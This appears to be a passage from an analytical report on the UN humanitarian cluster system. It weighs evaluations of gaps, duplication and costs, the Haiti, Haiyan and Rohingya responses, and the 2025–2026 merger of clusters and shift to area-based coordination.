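Holding back is probably riskiest when a lead has failed and nobody else knows it. The requirement that a lead explain its constraints is therefore more useful than it looks, because others can step in only once they know that the lead won't. But an agency that relies on its reputation to raise funds has reason to delay that explanation, so an agreed deadline would help.

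## Did the approach reduce gaps and duplication?

The cluster approach probably reduced duplication, and it brought more help in a few neglected areas of relief, such as protecting displaced people. It seems to have had a small effect on how much of the total need organizations met, and aid recipients in several countries noticed little change. The size of these effects is uncertain because none of the main evaluations could compare places that had clusters with similar places that didn't.

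### The main evaluations

Stoddard and colleagues evaluated the whole approach in 2007, as did Steets and colleagues in 2010. Two other evaluations cover large disasters in which clusters coordinated much of the international aid. *Inter-agency real-time evaluation in Haiti* (Grünewald and Binder, 2010) examines the response to an earthquake, and *IASC Inter-agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Typhoon Haiyan Response* (Hanley, Binas and colleagues, 2014) examines the response to a typhoon in the Philippines.

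| Evaluation | Fieldwork | People consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Stoddard and colleagues | Chad, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda, and Somalia (from Nairobi) | Over 400 interviewees and 334 survey respondents, none of them as aid recipients |
| Steets and colleagues | Chad, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territory, Uganda | Aid workers, donors and some officials, with group discussions among aid recipients |
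| Grünewald and Binder | Haiti, three months after the earthquake | About 170 people from institutions and about 150 other Haitians |
| Hanley and colleagues | Manila and three typhoon-hit regions, nine to ten months after the storm | Aid workers, officials and affected communities |

Stoddard and colleagues wanted concrete evidence, but most of their findings are the opinions of people who worked in or with the clusters. Many of them arrived after the clusters began and couldn't compare them with what came before, so the evaluators gave more weight to those who had been there longer. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the evaluators visited the capital and South Kivu, where most people agreed the system worked well, and dropped a planned trip to Katanga. They assumed they couldn't travel to Somalia, so they interviewed people about it from Nairobi, and learned too late that they could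 have gone.

Steets and colleagues had a better design. Their eight evaluators used the same 19 indicators in all six countries and asked aid recipients for their views. But a steering committee had chosen the countries, and all six had clusters. The evaluators looked for districts without clusters for comparison, but conditions there differed too much. They also tracked some crises over time, and found that security, funding, weather and the movement of people had changed at the same time as coordination.

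Clusters were introduced in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and Uganda while humanitarian funding was growing, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Between 2005 and 2006, funding in these countries rose 56% and the number of organizations receiving it rose 32%, according to Stoddard and colleagues. If more camps had latrines by the end of 2006, the reason may be that organizations had more money to build them. The clusters may have helped attract some of that money, but the evaluators thought political and humanitarian developments were the more likely cause of the increase.

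### What the first two evaluations concluded

In the 2007 survey, 68% of respondents said that clusters had improved the way organizations identified and responded to gaps. The question was meant for people who had also worked in emergencies without clusters, so they had some basis for comparison. But it asked about identifying gaps and responding to them together, so someone who had seen clusters identify gaps without filling them could still have reported an improvement.

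The respondents were also unrepresentative. UN staff made up 62% of them but only about 29% of relief workers, by a 2005 estimate. NGO staff made up 29% of respondents but about 64% of relief workers. Almost a third of respondents worked at headquarters, and only seven came from local NGOs. International NGOs rated the clusters lower than UN staff did on every question, so a representative sample would probably have given a figure below 68%. But these NGOs also put gap-filling among the areas that had improved most, so the result is less likely to reflect only UN agencies' approval of their own system.

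Respondents were more cautious about the approach as a whole. Half said it had added value, 43% said it had not yet done so but might, and 8% thought it was unlikely to.

Stoddard and colleagues concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs and that the approach had "begun, slowly, to add value". They found that clusters were better than earlier arrangements at finding gaps and directing organizations to them. Most of the gaps that organizations filled were small and within a single sector and area. The evaluators did not think better coordination could close the much larger gap between people's needs and what the whole relief system provided.

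Three years later, Steets and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Organizations in the countries they visited were paying clearly more attention to sexual violence and child protection, which had received little or none before. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, more people were getting help with water, schooling and nutrition. Most of the aid workers they interviewed could name a case in which a cluster had prevented duplication. But they judged the overall effect on coverage to be limited, partly because many clusters had never aimed to organize a response to the most important gaps.

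There is also some evidence that organizations obstructed each other less. Clusters in Haiti, Myanmar and Uganda agreed on common rates for paying people who worked on relief projects. Common rates make it harder for one project to draw workers away from another by paying more, though the evaluators didn't measure whether that had been happening.

Steets and colleagues concluded that the benefits "already slightly outweigh" the costs and shortcomings. This was a judgement, since they had no common unit for comparing benefits such as better attention to child protection with costs such as hours spent in meetings. The shortcomings they listed included the exclusion of local organizations and weak links between clusters. A reader who considers those problems more serious than they did could conclude from the same evidence that the costs were still greater.

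The IASC, which had introduced the clusters, asked for both evaluations, and most of the people interviewed worked within the system, which is a reason to be wary of the favorable findings. But both teams also reported serious failures, including the leads' reluctance to act as provider of last resort, so they seem unlikely to have exaggerated the benefits much on purpose. A more likely problem is that coordinators remember the overlaps they prevented and seldom hear about those they missed.

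### What the clusters cost

Donors gave more than $57 million through global appeals between April 2006 and March 2008 to set up the system. The money, about 0.74% of humanitarian aid, paid for things like training, stockpiles and standards. Clusters also had running costs in each country. In the occupied Palestinian territory, organizations received over $4.6 million for cluster coordination in 2009, and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo each cluster budgeted about $470,000 for 2010. Both sums were a little over 0.6% of the aid going to the country. Steets and colleagues put the total cost at less than 1% of humanitarian aid, not counting people's time.

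On these figures, a country that receives $100 million in aid would spend around $600,000 on coordination, so the clusters would pay for themselves if they prevented only about 0.6% of the aid from being wasted. After the tsunami, agencies in Sri Lanka and Aceh probably wasted a much larger share than that.

But staff time may be the larger cost. People who regularly represented their organizations in clusters typically said they spent about a quarter of their working time on coordination. If 70 organizations each sent one such person to a cluster, that would equal 17.5 full-time jobs. At an assumed $50,000 per job, this would cost $875,000 a year, nearly twice what a Congolese cluster budgeted for coordination. The real figure is probably lower, because many members attend only occasionally and organizations would have spent some of that time talking to one another anyway. Even so, the official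 figures leave out a large part of the cost, some of which falls on the small NGOs least able to afford it.

Steets and colleagues also defended the spending on the grounds that donors and agencies pay for coordination, while the people affected by a disaster suffer when there isn't any. An agency that looked only at its own budget would therefore tend to spend too little on coordination.

### Appointing a lead or sharing information?

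Clusters could have reduced gaps and duplication by putting one agency in charge of a sector, or just by getting organizations to share information, which doesn't require a lead agency.

UNHCR's work with displaced people is the best evidence that appointing a lead made a difference. Agencies already knew that displaced people needed protection, but in 2005 UNHCR became responsible for providing it in conflicts. UNHCR had not previously been present in south and central Somalia, but by 2007 it had a network of more than 30 national partners there, which monitored threats to displaced people and tracked where they went. In northern Uganda, where it had worked only with refugees, it expanded into protection and camp management for people displaced within the country.

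UNHCR and its partners told Stoddard and colleagues that UNHCR would have had a much smaller presence without the clusters. After UNICEF became the lead for water and sanitation, it put more staff and money into the sector, which increased coverage in the field.

One reason for caution about the UNHCR case is that the new responsibility came with new money. Donors gave all of the $2.9 million that the protection cluster requested in the 2006 global appeal, and they might have achieved something similar by simply paying UNHCR to work in Somalia. In Uganda people complained that UNHCR had arrived late, and its first staff were too junior and stayed too briefly. Monitoring threats also doesn't necessarily make people safer. In the 2007 survey, only 28% of those working on protection said that their cluster had added value, compared with 69% of those working on telecommunications, although both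 groups were small and the telecommunications respondents were mostly UN staff.

Another case from northern Uganda suggests that information was the deciding factor. The protection cluster found that organizations were running duplicate programmes in the same region. After they discussed it, one of them moved its programme to an area that lacked one, and nobody needed the authority to order the move. Two organizations in the Acehnese village of Setiabakti had done much the same without a cluster.

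Steets and colleagues found the clearest reductions in duplication where clusters had built databases to prevent it. The shelter clusters in Haiti and the occupied Palestinian territory and the education cluster in Uganda had such databases, which exposed people claiming support several times and teachers not turning up to work. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the food security cluster compiled tables of planned projects so that organizations could find overlaps before spending money on them. OCHA's general 3W table was less useful for planning because it was rarely detailed enough for local decisions and usually didn't show whether a project was under way or only an idea.

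Organizations that did not accept the leads' role still wanted the clusters' information. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières kept their independence from the clusters, but in almost every place Stoddard and colleagues examined, their staff attended meetings informally, shared what they knew and sorted out overlaps.

Sharing information did much less to stop agencies from repeating one another's surveys. Clusters shared the results of needs assessments in all six countries of the 2010 evaluation, yet people in Myanmar and Uganda said that different organizations kept asking them the same questions. Agencies use their own assessments to raise money and to start work in new areas, so each had a reason to carry out another one even if it knew that somebody else had already done one. By contrast, an organization that learns it is about to build a second clinic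 in a village will often be glad to build it elsewhere.

The two effects are also hard to separate because leads often produce the shared information. Many clusters began by mapping who was working where, and the lead agencies said they did this because of their new responsibilities. Clusters were more likely to have working information systems if the lead had kept a coordinator continuously in place for longer. In Myanmar, coordinators sometimes changed every few weeks, and the clusters lost information each time. A database also needs someone to keep it up to date. One system in Gaza, meant to record all relief activity, was very costly to set up, almost impossible to maintain and hard for local organizations to use.

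OCHA or an NGO could do this work, such as maintaining a database, in place of a lead agency if donors paid for it. Appointing a lead seems to have mattered most for work that agencies knew about but had left undone. Sharing information was often enough for organizations that were already at work and willing to move. However, the evidence comes from a handful of examples, many of which lead agencies supplied when evaluators asked for successes.

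### The Haiti earthquake

An earthquake struck Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, on 12 January 2010, killing about 230,000 people, by the government's estimate, and displacing more than two million. Haiti had already had clusters since early 2008, according to Binder and Grünewald (2010), who studied the country before the earthquake for the second global evaluation.

By May 2010 more than 1,000 international organizations had provided aid in Haiti, many of them small and inexperienced. The earthquake was a disaster about as large as the Indian Ocean tsunami but affected a much smaller area, so it severely tested whether clusters could handle the same kind of crowding. Grünewald and Binder found that the clusters were set up quickly and that money and staff were plentiful, but called the response a "missed opportunity" to turn these into timely results. Aid concentrated on the capital and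 neglected rural areas. Leadership was weak, and agencies struggled to collect and analyse information in time to inform decisions.

The cluster leads could not keep inexperienced organizations out of Haiti. Some clusters adapted by forming small advisory groups to settle strategy and technical questions, which the evaluators recommended for future disasters. The evaluators also singled out three clusters for strong leadership. The UN led the health and food clusters, but Haitian authorities led the water and sanitation cluster, so a cluster could be well run without an international lead.

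Much of the failure in Haiti had causes outside the clusters. The earthquake had hit the government and the UN mission, and many experienced Haitians left for the United States or Canada within days. Relief agencies were also used to working in camps and villages and were poorly prepared for a ruined city.

It is hard to judge how much credit the shelter cluster deserves in Haiti. It helped coordinate more than 80 agencies, and the IFRC called the distribution of emergency shelter there one of the fastest ever among large disasters. But the IFRC coordinated the cluster until November 2010, so it was praising its own work. Haiti's damage was also concentrated around one city, whereas the tsunami had hit coasts in 14 countries, so agencies might have distributed tarpaulins faster in Haiti than in Aceh even without a cluster.

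For the evaluation, two evaluators and a Haitian consultant spent three weeks in the country, when many of the staff from the first weeks had already gone home. They did not assess each cluster separately, and they could not tell how much worse things would have been without clusters. But they consulted residents of 15 settlements and traced the problems they found there back to the agencies, which makes their findings about late and uneven aid more convincing than a survey of coordinators would be.

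### Typhoon Haiyan

The cluster approach looked better after Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines on 8 November 2013, killing more than 6,000 people and leaving about four million homeless. Agencies sent 462 extra staff within three weeks. Hanley and colleagues reported that aid was somewhat uneven between areas but found no serious, lasting gaps. Coordination helped agencies avoid duplication, although it took a lot of staff and money and was hard to extend to the many organizations working outside the UN's response plan.

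The IFRC budgeted 761,688 Swiss francs to coordinate shelter after a storm that damaged or destroyed more than a million homes, or less than one franc per home.

It is uncertain how much of the success was due to the clusters. The Philippine government had a well-developed system for handling disasters and had sent a senior team to the area before the storm arrived. Private companies, Filipino charities and relatives abroad also gave help that the clusters didn't record. Most people who had fled returned home within days and began rebuilding, often with expensive loans. Hanley and colleagues said that without better data on everybody else's help, it was difficult to tell how much the international agencies had contributed. It is even harder to tell how much coordination contributed to the agencies' work.

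Comparing regions doesn't settle the matter either, because they differed in more than how the response was coordinated. International agencies worked closely with local government from early on in the provinces around Cebu and Roxas, while around Tacloban the two sides ran separate systems for months. But Tacloban's region also had far worse damage, more complicated politics and many more international staff. Any of these could have made the response there harder and also led the two sides to work separately.

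Haiti and the Philippines can't be compared directly, for much the same reasons. Clusters in the Philippines had a capable government to work with and a population that recovered quickly. The better result there shows that clusters can be part of a response with few gaps, but not that clusters had improved since 2010.

### Evaluations since 2024

More recent evaluations have not solved the problem of measurement. Evaluators who examined WHO's leadership of the Global Health Cluster in 2024 and 2025 found it highly relevant and efficient for its limited resources, and thought it had achieved many of its strategic objectives, according to EMPHNET's *Evaluation of WHO’s coordination in health emergencies helps guide humanitarian reforms*, a summary from a public health network. They also wanted better monitoring, so that the cluster could show what its members achieved together. Stoddard and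 colleagues found in 2007 that clusters had not improved monitoring, so this weakness has lasted for most of the system's history.

A global cluster can meet most of its objectives without anyone knowing whether more sick people got treatment as a result. It is fairly easy to check an objective such as producing guidance or training coordinators, but much harder to find out whether it led to more people being treated.

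WFP has synthesized evaluations of its own role in UN coordination, in the context of the funding cuts and the reset. A synthesis can show whether the same strengths and problems recur in different countries, which is useful when each evaluation covers only a few places. But it can't supply a comparison group if the original evaluations didn't have one.

### Why affected people saw little change

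Steets and colleagues heard from aid recipients in Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territory, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, who did not describe any marked change in the amount or quality of aid when the clusters began. This discouraging result is the most direct evidence available on whether clusters helped the people they were meant to help.

Clusters may still have had a real but small benefit. Suppose a tenth of all aid duplicates other aid, and clusters prevent half of that duplication. Agencies could then provide about 5% more useful help with the same money, so a family that had been getting 20 litres of water a day would get 21. That would be a good return on spending 0.6% of aid on coordination, but the family would probably not notice the extra litre, especially if fighting or a funding cut changed its supply by much more in the same year.

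Reducing duplication can even look like a loss to the people receiving aid. A household that used to get two sets of blankets now gets one, and it can't see that the other went to a family in the next valley. The clearest gains were also for particular groups, such as survivors of sexual violence. They may have been much better off, but people in a general camp discussion would hardly have mentioned it.

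Other explanations are less favourable to the clusters. Much of their work went into meetings and funding appeals, which helped agencies long before anyone else and may never have helped others at all. As Steets and colleagues stressed, a cluster that has shared its information still has to decide which gaps matter most and find someone to fill them, and many clusters never took those steps. Coordination also couldn't make up for a lack of money or access.

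The evaluators could not tell how much each of these explanations contributed. The lack of perceived change makes a large improvement in overall coverage unlikely, because people would probably have noticed if far more of them had started getting water or shelter. It is much weaker evidence about whether the clusters saved money by preventing waste.

### What a convincing test would need

A better test would compare similar districts with and without clusters, using household surveys from before and after the clusters began. The surveys should count the families that organizations missed and those they served twice. A cluster's own records wouldn't be enough, because they leave out organizations that don't report to it.

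It would be wrong to withhold coordination from a district just for research. But in a long crisis, a lead agency may not have enough coordinators to start work in every district at once. It could then draw lots to decide which districts go first, and evaluators could compare those districts with the ones still waiting.

Such a test would have to be large. Suppose organizations miss 20% of households without clusters and 15% with them. If each household's chance of being missed were independent of its neighbours', evaluators would need to survey about 900 households on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. In practice, households in the same district tend to be missed together, because the same road is closed or the same charity has left. With 50 households surveyed in each district and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the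 number needed rises by a factor of:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

That makes about 3,100 households in 62 districts in each group, or around 124 districts in all. Few countries with clusters have that many comparable districts that researchers can reach safely, so the test might have to cover several countries.

To separate the effect of a lead from that of shared information, evaluators could divide the districts into four groups:

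| | No shared database | Shared database |
|---|---|---|
| No lead | Existing arrangements | Information only |
| Lead agency | Lead only | Both |

The same 124 districts could serve for both comparisons if a lead helped about equally with and without a database. But leads seem to be one of the main reasons databases get built and kept up to date, so the two may well work better together. Testing for a combined effect of the same size would take about four times as many districts.

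Evaluators would also have to account for organizations moving between areas. When the organization in northern Uganda gave up its duplicate programme, it took its help to another area. If that area had been in the comparison group, the cluster's success would have improved the results for districts without clusters. Researchers would need to compare districts far enough apart that organizations rarely move between them, or measure results across a whole region.

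The humanitarian reset may offer a cheaper opportunity to evaluate the approach, since clusters are closing or merging in different countries at different times. Evaluators could compare people's needs before and after each closure. But agencies are likely to close clusters first where the crisis is easing or money has run out, and either would affect needs on its own. Evaluators would also need good records from before the closures, and the clusters expect to lose many of the staff who keep them.

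## What happens to needs that fall between two leads?

Dividing relief by sector gives each sector an accountable lead, but some needs span two sectors. A school without water, for example, is partly the responsibility of the education lead and partly that of the water lead. Such needs can go unmet, or several clusters can claim them. Relief organizations have mostly dealt with them through meetings between clusters. Since 2025 they have also been merging clusters and coordinating more of their work by geographic area.

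### Borders between sectors

In their 2010 evaluation, Steets and colleagues found problems in several areas where clusters' responsibilities meet. The water, education and health clusters overlapped in their work on water and sanitation in schools. In Haiti, the clusters failed to deal with conflicts over the use of schools as shelters, and in Myanmar and Uganda they neglected land issues.

The evaluators described these cases only briefly, but a block of school latrines shows how such problems can arise. The education cluster sees the latrines as part of a working school, the water cluster sees them as sanitation, and the health cluster sees them as disease prevention. If each cluster plans a block, the school may get two, and if each expects another to build it, the school gets none. Appointing a lead for every sector doesn't prevent this, because all three sectors already have one.

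When the shelter cluster houses families in classrooms, the education cluster loses a school. This can happen even when both leads do their jobs well. Somebody has to decide how long the families can stay or find them another building, and neither lead can make that decision for the other.

Land disputes affect even more sectors. Displaced people may go home and find someone else farming their plot. Until the dispute is settled, a shelter agency can't safely build there, and another agency can't safely hand out seed for the land. The lawyers who could help may belong to the protection cluster, which has its own priorities.

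As with agencies, the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of clusters. The 11 clusters that existed before the reset made 55 pairs, or 105 counting the protection cluster's four specialist sub-areas separately. Most pairs rarely share a problem, so the number of pairs is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why clusters need a common way to handle shared problems.

Three clusters had such broad subjects that their work overlapped with that of the others. The camp cluster was supposed to bring all services together in each camp but lacked the capacity to do so effectively. Some organizations in the protection cluster regarded access to any kind of aid as a human right, so the cluster could end up collecting the same information as OCHA. The early recovery cluster sometimes took on what the others had missed. In Haiti it set up a task force on street cleaning, which people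 appreciated, but it usually had neither the mandate nor the staff to follow up on the gaps it found.

### Why meetings between clusters settled so little

By custom, OCHA and the Humanitarian Coordinator were responsible for coordination between clusters. But OCHA's role was poorly defined, and the IASC was still drafting guidance on the subject in 2010. Cluster representatives met, but Steets and colleagues found that they mostly exchanged information. They didn't look systematically for gaps and overlaps, or follow up on the ones they identified.

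One reason was that cluster coordinators and their agencies' country heads met separately. Coordinators knew about problems on the ground but often couldn't commit their agency's money or staff. The country heads could, but they mostly treated their own meeting, the country team, as a meeting of agencies rather than clusters, and often knew too little about their own cluster to speak for it. A problem such as water in schools could therefore come up among coordinators who couldn't settle it and never reach the country heads who could.

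Agencies also had little to gain from taking on a shared problem. It costs an agency almost nothing to tell others about its work, but fixing a problem that belongs partly to another cluster takes money, and the other cluster may get much of the credit.

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, again the exception, each cluster drew up recommendations, which the inter-cluster and country-level meetings followed up. If an issue needed several clusters, they set up a temporary group to deal with it. In North Kivu, written terms of reference set out the purpose, membership and schedule of each level of coordination. None of this required merging clusters or giving anyone authority over another agency. Temporary groups were rare elsewhere, although Myanmar had one on water scarcity and the occupied Palestinian territory had several on drought.

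The evaluators also found a clear correlation, across countries and provinces, between stronger OCHA offices and clusters that worked better, but the offices may not have been the cause. OCHA might, for instance, have found it easier to build a strong office where a response was already well funded.

### Why cash has no obvious place

Cash aid can fall under several clusters at once because people spend it as they choose. Suppose a family receives $100 and spends $55 on food, $30 on rent and $15 on medicine. Nobody knows that split until the family has spent the money. If the food, shelter and health clusters each record the whole grant, together they will report a total of $300 in aid. If none of them records it, another agency may deliver food that the family has already bought.

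The leads also have to agree on the size of the grant, which should reflect the price of everything it is meant to cover. One of them could take charge of all cash aid, but that agency would then influence spending in every other lead's sector. A separate cash cluster would overlap with every other cluster.

IOM's chart of the coordination structure for the Rohingya response in Bangladesh showed named leads for ten sectors. It listed a "Transfers Working Group", presumably for cash transfers, separately and marked it as still to be confirmed. Chaiban and Waaijman recommended more cash aid that serves several sectors, but none of the eight clusters they proposed was for cash. UNHCR and WFP have been working on cash coordination with each other, which may reduce overlaps between them but doesn't give the whole system a lead for cash.

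### Refugees and displaced people in the same place

Lead responsibility also depends on people's legal status. Refugees fall outside the clusters, and UNHCR coordinates aid to them through the Refugee Coordination Model, in which its country representative leads the whole response. The sector groups in a refugee response may look much like clusters, and the same agencies may chair them. But UNHCR coordinates between sectors, as OCHA does elsewhere, according to the Food Security Cluster's *The Humanitarian Architecture*.

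The *Joint UNHCR-OCHA Note on Mixed Situations Coordination in Practice*, issued on 24 April 2014, sets rules for countries that have both a Humanitarian Coordinator and a refugee operation led by UNHCR. *Refugee Coordination Model (RCM)*, an entry in UNHCR's emergency handbook, explains that if refugees and internally displaced people live in the same place, either the clusters or the refugee sectors can deliver aid to both. The choice depends on the local context, where the two groups live, how large they are, and which system can serve them better. The heads of UNHCR and OCHA make the decision.

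Even when the delivery of aid is shared, UNHCR remains accountable for the refugees and the Humanitarian Coordinator for the displaced people. In a 2014 text quoted in *Lessons from Refugee Response Coordination*, UNHCR ruled out transferring accountability for refugees to any other body.

Suppose 40,000 displaced people and 20,000 refugees depend on the same pump, and the water cluster serves them all. UNHCR places a refugee expert in the cluster, and the engineers can handle the town's water supply as a single project. But the two groups still have separate plans and separate funding appeals. If the appeals split the cost of a new pump by population and donors don't fund the refugee appeal, a third of the money is missing. Although the rules prevent two agencies from building separate pumps, they don't make anyone responsible for the whole pump.

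In 2025 Chaiban and Waaijman still found coordination in these settings fragmented and confusing. They mostly recommended carrying out the 2014 note, but also wanted joint appeals with a common funding framework, which would address problems like the missing third. According to UNHCR's *Strategic partnerships, including coordination* (2026), UNHCR and OCHA had introduced simpler arrangements in 16 countries by March 2026 but had not yet written a joint memorandum on how they would work together.

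### Two leads for the Rohingya

In Bangladesh, IOM and UNHCR disputed who should lead a refugee response. From 25 August 2017, violence by Myanmar's army drove nearly 750,000 Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, across the border in about three months. Because they had all left their country, the refugee model applied rather than the 2014 rules for mixed populations, and UNHCR should have led. A 2022 version of IOM's own emergency manual gives UNHCR the lead in refugee crises and describes IOM as a partner.

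Bangladesh's government had recognized only about 34,000 Rohingya, in two registered camps, as refugees. It classified the others as "undocumented Myanmar nationals" and had asked IOM to coordinate aid to them. After other agencies criticized its coordination, IOM designed a new structure in 2016 that closely resembled the cluster system. When the mass arrivals began a year later, UNHCR spent the first two weeks unsure whether it could work outside the registered camps. A directive from the prime minister in mid-September allowed it to.

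From January 2018, the country heads of IOM and UNHCR jointly led the international response with the Resident Coordinator, who heads the UN's work in the country. A senior coordinator in Cox's Bazar, the district where the refugees lived, reported to all three. IOM and UNHCR each managed the camps for about half of the refugees.

UNHCR commissioned an evaluation of the first year of the response, and the lead evaluator visited four times. Sida, Jahan and colleagues (2018), in *Independent evaluation of UNHCR's emergency response to the Rohingya refugees influx*, found that the three leaders often delayed difficult decisions because they couldn't agree. Staff also passed disputes up to senior managers unnecessarily, and UNHCR had to lobby other agencies to consider protection. The evaluators saw "no single entity in charge", and so no clear accountability.

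Dividing the camps between IOM and UNHCR also caused problems. The two agencies planned their sites by different criteria, worked to different quality standards, and built separate data systems whose results they did not share. Sida and Schenkenberg (2019) reported these findings in *Synthesis of Rohingya Response Evaluations of IOM, UNICEF and UNHCR*, which compared the evaluations that the three agencies had commissioned. They concluded that combining parts of the cluster approach with the refugee model had been a poor decision.

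It is less clear how much the divided lead harmed refugees. In July 2018, 61% of women had no access to a women's centre, down from 87% at the start of the year. Sida and colleagues thought the coordination arrangements might partly explain the uneven coverage. But the camps were also very short of land, with the largest settlement twice as densely populated as Dhaka, and the government restricted what agencies could build. Some failures had simpler causes. UNHCR did not receive a delivery of 80,000 locks and chains until August 2018, and the evaluators thought agencies could have handed out locks much earlier.

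The response also kept most people alive. Death rates stayed below emergency thresholds for most of the first year, whereas about 10,000 Rohingya had died in camps in Bangladesh in 1978. Having two leads may even have helped in the first weeks, because IOM already had the government's permission to coordinate aid outside the registered camps and UNHCR was unsure whether it did.

The three agencies' evaluators disagreed about who should have led. UNHCR's evaluators wanted UNHCR to become the single lead, and UNICEF's also thought the agencies had wasted time designing something new when a refugee model already existed. IOM's evaluators explained that IOM had taken on the role because the government asked it to. The UNICEF evaluation is probably the most useful evidence, since UNICEF was not competing for the lead. The synthesis adds less independent support than it seems to, because one of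 its two authors, Lewis Sida, also led UNHCR's evaluation.

The case for a single lead is strong, but the choice was not entirely up to the agencies. A host government that rejects the word "refugee" can also reject the refugee agency as lead. The agencies could still have taken the dispute to the IASC, which never discussed it. UNICEF's evaluators criticized the lack of discussion, although UNICEF apparently hadn't asked for one. Sida and Schenkenberg pointed to the wider problem that agencies judge their country heads mainly on the agency's own results. A manager who gives up the lead for the good of the response may get no credit for it.

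By 2026 UNHCR was leading or co-leading the joint plan for the Rohingya. Nearly 1.2 million Rohingya now live in Bangladesh, according to Oxfam's *Rohingya crisis enters tenth year* (2026), and in 2025 donors supplied only 46% of the $934.5 million that the agencies requested.

### From eleven clusters to eight

In June 2025 Chaiban and Waaijman proposed reducing the 11 global clusters and four protection sub-areas to eight clusters:

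| Before | Proposed |
|---|---|
| Shelter; camp management; housing and land rights (a protection sub-area) | One cluster for land and shelter |
| Protection; child protection, gender-based violence and mine action (sub-areas) | One protection cluster |
| Logistics; telecommunications | One service cluster |
| Early recovery | No cluster; links to development work instead |
| Education; food security; health; nutrition; water | Unchanged |

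They listed eight criteria for merging clusters. Six were about whether two clusters had the same partners, expertise, government ministries, delivery channels, target population and objectives. The other two were shared sources of funding and gains in efficiency.

During consultations, people had also suggested merging health with nutrition. Chaiban and Waaijman accepted that the two shared some partners and might use the same distribution channels. But they argued that the specialized organizations and ministries were often different, and that health agencies concentrate on medical care and nutrition agencies on what people eat. Nutrition also depends on food security as much as on health. They feared that a merged cluster would neglect specific goals. They rejected merging water with shelter for similar reasons, and because many people who need clean water have not lost their homes.

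These arguments are sensible but not conclusive. The proposal's criteria had no weights or scores, so another team could have used the same list and merged health with nutrition. Chaiban worked for UNICEF and Waaijman for Save the Children, and the proposal left intact all the clusters their organizations led: education, nutrition and water. That is a reason to want the scoring made public, though it doesn't prove bias, especially as child protection, which UNICEF also led, lost its separate status.

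A more serious weakness is that similar clusters are not necessarily the ones that lose needs between them. Education and shelter have little in common, yet in Haiti they needed the same buildings. The mergers change only some of the borders where Steets and colleagues found trouble:

| Problem in 2010 | Under the eight clusters |
|---|---|
| Water in schools | Still three clusters |
| Schools used as shelters | Still two clusters |
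| Land issues | The shelter cluster covers housing and land rights |
| Farm and non-farm livelihoods | No early recovery cluster to handle the non-farm part |

The reform cuts the number of possible pairs from 105 to 28, but merging two groups may only move the gap between them inside the new cluster. UNICEF's evaluators in Bangladesh found weak links between child protection and education, although UNICEF led on both. A single lead can at least order its own staff to cooperate, while two separate agencies can't give each other orders. But someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

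Small specialties can also lose attention in a large cluster. The three groups that formed the shelter cluster had the equivalent of about 34 full-time global staff in August 2025, but only about two worked on housing and land rights, according to *SAG meeting* (2025), from the shelter cluster's advisory group. Chaiban and Waaijman themselves warned that mergers could cause the system to lose expertise and lead to expensive, poor-quality responses. They recommended plans for passing on specialist knowledge.

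Under the proposal, country teams could merge clusters further and would still open only the ones they needed. A country with little acute malnutrition, for example, might not need a nutrition cluster.

### What had changed by late 2026

The agencies have carried out most of the global reorganization. IOM and the IFRC took over the new shelter, land and site cluster in January 2026. Within it, the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large charity, still leads on housing and land issues, according to the IFRC. This keeps a named specialist in charge of a small subject but also preserves part of the old division.

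Change has been slower within countries. In March 2026 UNHCR still led or co-led the shelter cluster in 17 of 36 countries, to keep operations running and support national coordination. An abrupt handover could have left people without help. Until these countries change leads, the global lead and the country lead will often be different agencies.

The Global Protection Cluster reported that the protection cluster and its former sub-areas formed one global team in February 2026, and that the IASC issued guidance on the merger in March. The logistics and telecommunications clusters were easier to combine because WFP already led both. The telecommunications cluster (ETC) reported that their coordinators held two workshops in December 2025 to plan a 2026 rollout.

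Afghanistan began its own review in November 2024, before the funding crisis. Organizations there moved camp management and land rights into the shelter cluster and merged the other sub-areas into protection, according to the *Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan Afghanistan 2026*. They also combined several working groups and expected the new structure to be fully in place in early 2026.

No published evaluation seems to show whether the mergers have reduced gaps or duplication. IOM and the IFRC said their cooperation after floods in Sri Lanka showed that integrated coordination could speed up help, but they were describing their own work and gave no figures. The agencies expected savings from fewer meetings and fewer layers, but Chaiban and Waaijman left calculating the costs and savings to a later plan.

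Any evaluation of the mergers would have to account for the narrowing of response plans to the most urgent needs, which Lilly and Pearson described as the reset's centrepiece. If a plan no longer includes a village, an unmet need there may disappear from the clusters' records. Fewer recorded gaps would therefore be weak evidence that the mergers had worked.

### Coordinating by area

Another remedy is to coordinate by place. One body takes responsibility for a district or a group of villages and deals with all the sectors there. Its coordinator can visit a school, see that it has no water and that families are sleeping in the classrooms, and bring the right organizations together. Coordination by sector and by area make different problems easy to miss:

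| | By sector | By area |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to notice | A district that a sector has neglected | A school without water |
| Easier to miss | A need that several sectors share | People just outside the boundary |
| Technical standards | Easier to keep consistent | May differ between neighbouring areas |
| What a coordinator must know | One subject in many places | Many subjects in one place |

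The country team in Sudan has put part of this into practice. In September 2025 it chose 17 priority localities in Darfur, Kordofan, Khartoum and Aj Jazirah, where organizations were to jointly expand their work across sectors. A smaller operational team coordinates the response there, according to the *Sudan Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan 2026*.

Coordinating by area can also take fewer people. If each of the eight clusters placed a coordinator in each of the 17 localities, they would need 136 coordinators. One coordinator per locality plus eight national specialists would be 25 people. The smaller team would be much cheaper, but a locality might have nobody who knows enough about, say, cholera or mine clearance to recognize a bad plan.

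There is little evidence yet on whether the Sudanese arrangement works. More than half of households in Sudan said the aid they received did not meet their priority needs. That figure covers the whole country, so it doesn't show whether people in the 17 localities were better served than people elsewhere.

Dividing work by area can go wrong, as it did in the Rohingya camps, where standards and data came to differ between IOM's camps and UNHCR's. Sector groups that covered all the camps did not prevent this, because they had to reconcile the rules of two powerful agencies without authority over either. Sudan's localities are less likely to diverge in this way, because one team oversees them all.

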